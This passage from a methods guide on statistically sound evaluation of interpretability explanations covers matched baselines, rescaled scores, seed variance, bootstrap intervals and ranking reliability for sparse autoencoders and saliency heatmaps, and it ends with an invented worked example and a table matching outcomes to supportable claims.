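"Superb" scores better on sufficiency, and "recommend" scores better on comprehensiveness. Both metrics are valid, and the choice between them depends on the claim. Sufficiency is needed to show that the selected word is nearly enough to produce the prediction, and comprehensiveness is needed to show that the prediction depends on the word.

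Sometimes the setting narrows the choice. Shanklin and colleagues studied the notices US lenders must send to list their principal reasons for refusing credit. They found that this setting justified some choices in one bank's proposed procedure and left others open. Before running the test, researchers should write down any choice that the setting leaves open.

### Matching what each method gets

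| What to match | How to match it | Unfair result it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity level | Compare at several sizes, counted in the same units | A method looks more faithful because it keeps more parts |
| Place in the network | Use the same layer and the same point within it | A baseline looks bad because of where researchers measured it, as with neurons after the down projection |
| Data and labels | Use the same examples and count every label, including those used to pick latents | A method wins because its examples were easier or it saw more labels |
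| Tuning effort | Try the same number of settings and choose between them on separate data | A method wins because it had more chances to get lucky |
| Compute | Allow the same training data or number of network runs, or plot score against cost | A longer run looks like a better design |
| Dictionary size | Offer the same number of units to choose from | The best of many units looks good by chance |

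The AxBench dispute included a data mismatch, because the LoRA score came from harder concepts than the newer SAE scores.

Unequal tuning is an easily overlooked source of bias. Suppose that two methods are equally good and that random noise moves each score by about 0.02 (one standard deviation). If the researchers try 20 settings of their own method, report the best score, and run the baseline once, their method will appear better by about 0.037 on average. Choosing the setting on one set of examples and reporting the score on another removes most of this advantage if the noise comes from the examples. The researchers should still try 20 settings of the baseline, because some settings really are better than others.

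Using identical settings for two methods doesn't guarantee that they are equally well tuned. Korznikov and colleagues gave their trained and frozen SAEs the same hyperparameters, which rules out extra tuning of the trained ones. But in one setting on Llama-3-8B, a frozen SAE explained 0% of the variance and scored 0.500 on probing, which is chance. That control had failed to train, so beating it isn't evidence about learned features. Korznikov and colleagues also reported a version of the control that did work. Researchers should check that a baseline performs sensibly before comparing a method with it.

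The comparison should not equalize the extra information deliberately given to an upper reference, or the property that the paper's claim is about. For example, if the claim is that a new method needs less compute, the comparison should match the methods' scores and report how much compute each one used.

### The rescaled score

Scores from different tests have different ranges, so it helps to put them on a scale where the random control scores 0 and the upper reference scores 1. Let M be the method's score, C the control's and U the upper reference's. A linear scale has the form pM + q. Requiring pC + q = 0 and pU + q = 1 gives p = 1/(U − C) and q = −C/(U − C), so:

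Rescaled score = (M − C) / (U − C)

The formula also works when lower scores are better, because both differences change sign. For the score of 2.9 in the four-feature model, it gives −0.1/−1.0 = 0.1.

The same idea helps with a pair of scores from the frozen-SAE study. On probing with one latent, the trained SAE scored 0.72 and its control, with a frozen decoder, scored 0.69. Guessing gives 0.50. Taking guessing as C, the trained SAE as U and the control as M gives:

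(0.69 − 0.50) / (0.72 − 0.50) = 0.19 / 0.22 = 86%

The control keeps 86% of the trained SAE's above-chance score (87% using unrounded scores), so most of that score doesn't require learned decoder directions. Changing C and U changes what the percentage measures. If a probe on the full activations scored 0.95 (an invented figure), the trained SAE would cover (0.72 − 0.69)/(0.95 − 0.69), or 12%, of the distance from the control to the probe. Both percentages describe the same gap of 0.03, so a paper should always report the raw scores beside them.

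The rescaled score can mislead in several ways, one of which is using a floor that is too low. On probing with five latents, Chanin's random SAE with matched L0 reached 0.744, against 0.858 for the trained SAE. With the trained SAE as the ceiling, another SAE that scored 0.801 would have a rescaled score of 84% if the floor were guessing, but only 50% if it were the random SAE.

An explanation can also score above the upper reference. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features of artificial activations and compared it with trained SAEs on SAEBench's test of removing a spurious correlation. At the standard setting, 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the perfect one. Their rescaled scores would exceed 100%, which points to a fault in the test.

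A small distance between C and U makes the score unstable. If the errors in the three scores are small and independent, with standard errors σ, and s is the rescaled score, then approximately:

Variance of s = [σ_M² + (1 − s)²σ_C² + s²σ_U²] / (U − C)²

If every raw score has a standard error of 0.01, a rescaled score of s = 0.5 has a standard error of 0.03 when U − C is 0.4, but 0.31 when U − C is 0.04. In the second case, the true value behind a reported 50% could easily be 0% or 100%.

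The formula includes the control's own error, which researchers sometimes leave out. *Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), which evaluates explanations of heart-recording classifiers, holds its random baseline fixed when it computes intervals. This is reasonable because that baseline depends only on the shape of the region being scored. But a frozen SAE comes out differently on each training run, so the interval should include that variation.

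### Seeds and paired differences

A single run can give a correlation with the wrong sign. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measured how well the importance scores of 20 randomly drawn SAE latents matched the effects of steering with them. The correlation was −0.083 with the first random seed. Over ten seeds it averaged +0.264, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.382.

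Seeds can vary the evaluation, the training of the explanation method or the training of the network, and a paper should say which. For noise in the evaluation, Chanin gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that is reliable at the 95% level:

Smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

Here s is the standard deviation across seeds, S is the number of seeds per SAE, and t comes from the t-distribution and is larger when s is estimated from fewer runs. With one seed per SAE and s estimated from five earlier runs, the threshold is 3.93s. The paper reports thresholds of about 1.6s for three seeds and 1.0s for five, but its formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s. For probing with one latent, s is 0.009, so the threshold falls from 0.035 with one seed to about 0.020 with three.

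That covers only the noise from rerunning a test on the same SAE. Korznikov and colleagues report larger variation over their three seeds, with 0.721 ± 0.026 for the trained SAE and 0.692 ± 0.014 for the control. These figures give a 95% interval for the gap of roughly −0.02 to 0.08. The best estimate is that the control keeps 86% of the above-chance score, but the true figure could be from about 63% to 111%, even if the trained SAE's score is treated as exact.

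Comparing the methods on the same examples makes small gaps easier to detect, because some examples are hard for every method. If the two methods' scores have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B across examples and a correlation of r, then:

Variance of the difference = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B

For example, two sets of scores on the same 400 images might each have a standard deviation of 0.2, with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives a standard error of 0.014 for the average difference, so a gap of 0.02 looks like noise. Subtracting the scores image by image reduces the standard error to 0.0045, which is small enough to distinguish the same gap clearly from noise.

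A bootstrap turns these differences into an interval. Thousands of times, the researcher draws a new set of examples from the original set, allowing repeats, and computes the average difference. The interval covers the middle 95% of these averages. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a version for several seeds, which redraws the seeds first and then the images within each chosen seed, using the same draws for both methods.

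Repeated runs on one example don't count as new examples. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP and LIME on tabular data, therefore resamples whole instances, keeping each one's repeats together. Treating ten repeats for each of 100 patients as 1,000 independent results could make an interval about three times too narrow.

Having many images doesn't make up for having few seeds. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) compares heatmaps for networks that predict where a person is looking, using 2,996 images and five training seeds. A bootstrap over those images alone would leave out the differences between networks trained from different seeds. Resampling the seeds as well helps only if there are enough of them, since with three seeds, one resample in nine picks the same seed three times.

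Reporting an interval is more informative than only saying that a result is significant. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a language model to describe SAE latents, reports a lead of 6.7 points over existing descriptions on one measure, with an interval from 0.7 to 12.7. The lead is probably real, but it could be too small to matter.

The comparison also needs enough random controls. With B controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when none of them does as well as the method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 controls are enough to get below 0.05, whereas with three the p-value can't be below 0.25.

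Comparing methods at several sparsity levels and with several replacement values carries the same risk of false positives. Holm's correction is a simple way to control it. With six tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/6, the next at most 0.05/5, and so on, stopping at the first failure. A comparison against a random control would need at least 119 random draws to pass the first step.

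### Rankings that change from image to image

A precise average can hide large disagreements between individual images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using a network that classifies the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They scored four saliency methods and an edge detector on all 10,000 test images. The four saliency methods were the size of the gradient, gradient-times-input, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation).

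They removed up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and recorded the average fall in the network's confidence. A third metric removed single pixels and correlated each fall with that pixel's importance. They then measured how consistently each metric ranked the heatmaps from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

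An α of 1 means that the ranking is the same on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than random ones would. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. With only two methods, α reaches 0.65 when the same method wins on about 90% of images. If one method wins on 60%, α is only 0.04, even though 10,000 images would clearly show which method wins more often.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detector | Mean colour, saliency methods only | Random colours, saliency methods only |
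|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first, 20 pixels | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most important first, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The highest α was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images. Without the edge detector, α was 0.37. An easy baseline can therefore make a metric look more reliable at separating real methods than it is, so α should also be computed without the baselines.

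The average rankings changed too. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient-times-input did best with the mean colour as the replacement, and SHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best, and gradient-times-input came last.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics with each other across images. If a heatmap is good, the model's confidence should fall a lot when the most important pixels are removed first and only a little when the least important are removed first. If the two metrics agreed, their raw scores would therefore be negatively correlated, but the correlations were between 0.11 and 0.77. The paper doesn't mention reversing the sign of either score. A likely explanation is that the model loses confidence quickly on some photographs whichever pixels are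 removed, so both metrics partly measure how fragile the prediction is.

These results come from one network and one dataset, and the paper presents them as an example of what can go wrong. Later work has found better and worse cases. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reports α values from 0.49 to 0.85 on ImageNet for metrics that compare heatmaps with a known correct answer. Knowing the answer evidently makes metrics more reliable, although reliability still varied with the network.

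*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six network designs and four datasets. Rankings often differed between settings but were very consistent across checkpoints from one training run. Testing on several checkpoints instead of several networks can therefore make a ranking look more general than it is.

Many papers measure agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is based on how many pairs of methods two rankings put in the same order. If there are no ties, the share of matching pairs is (1 + τ)/2, so 95% of pairs match at τ = 0.9 and 60% match at τ = 0.2. Stassin and colleagues found no two faithfulness metrics that were significantly correlated on every network and dataset they tried. Changing the replacement value in pixel flipping sometimes brought τ below 0.2.

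A metric can rank methods consistently and still be wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) compared 16 kinds of heatmap across 15 combinations of dataset and network, and its metric ranked SmoothGrad first almost every time. But in ROAR, plain SmoothGrad did worse than random scores, so at least one of the two tests must be measuring something other than faithfulness to the original network.

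SAE benchmarks have similar trouble with close comparisons. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On several measures, including probing with one latent, each seed produced a different winner. Picking winners at random would give three different winners 38% of the time. Only seven of 34 measures separated the variants better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. The average rank correlation between measures was 0.44 for SAEs that differed a lot and 0.08 for the similar variants. It is therefore especially hard to support a claim of a small improvement to an existing design, which is one of the most common kinds of claim.

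### A worked example

In this invented example, researchers claim that their new heatmap method, NewMap, finds small areas of a photograph that preserve the network's prediction better than Grad-CAM's do.

Grad-CAM is the comparison that could refute the claim. The plain gradient is the simple method. The random control gives each photograph NewMap's heatmap for a different photograph. The upper reference is a greedy search that runs the test and at each step adds the patch that most improves the result.

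The metric is the probability of the original class when the network sees only the top 5%, 10% or 20% of patches. Either the dataset's mean colour or a blurred copy of the photograph replaces the remaining patches. NewMap uses the mean colour internally, so blur is the fairer test.

NewMap runs the network 200 times per photograph. To match this, the researchers average the gradient and Grad-CAM over 200 slightly noisy copies of each photograph. For each method, they choose among ten settings using photographs that are not in the test set. They then test all the methods on 500 photographs and five separately trained networks.

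| Heatmap | Mean colour, 5% | Mean colour, 10% | Mean colour, 20% | Blur, 5% | Blur, 10% | Blur, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Gradient | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| NewMap | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Greedy search | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

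A paired bootstrap over networks and photographs gives these differences between NewMap and Grad-CAM, with 95% intervals:

| Replacement value | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | +0.07 (0.04 to 0.10) | +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Blur | +0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.01) |

Correcting for six comparisons would widen the intervals by at most about 35%, and the same four intervals would still exclude zero. NewMap wins at 5% with both replacement values. At 10% it has a clear lead only with the mean colour, which it also uses internally. At 20% it ties with one value and loses with the other.

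The results support the conclusion that, on these networks and photographs, NewMap's top 5% of patches preserve more of the prediction than Grad-CAM's. NewMap's rescaled score at 5% is 50% with either replacement value, compared with 33% and 38% for Grad-CAM. A score of 50% also means that the greedy search found much better selections than NewMap did. The results don't support a claim of general improvement, although reporting only the averages over all six columns, 0.46 for NewMap and 0.43 for Grad-CAM, could have suggested one.

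### Which claim each outcome supports

Authors can use the table below to word a conclusion, and reviewers can use it to check one. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. To claim that two methods are equally good, researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and show that the interval contains only smaller differences.

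| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Ties with the random control | None for the method on this test. The test itself may be at fault, especially if an upper reference also does no better |
| Beats the random control only | The score depends on the information that the control randomised |
| Ties with the simple method | The new method is as good as the simple one on this test, so its extra complexity needs another justification |
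| Beats the simple method but loses to the established one | The extra complexity gains something, but the method is not an improvement on current practice |
| Beats the established method at one sparsity level | An advantage for explanations of that size |
| Wins with one replacement value | An advantage under that definition of a missing part |
| Wins on one metric | An advantage in what that metric measures, reported alongside the metrics on which it lost or tied |
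| Leads, but the interval includes zero | No advantage yet. More seeds or examples might show one |
| Wins every comparison but stays far below the upper reference | The best of the methods tested, with room to improve |
| Matches a valid upper reference | As good as this test can show |
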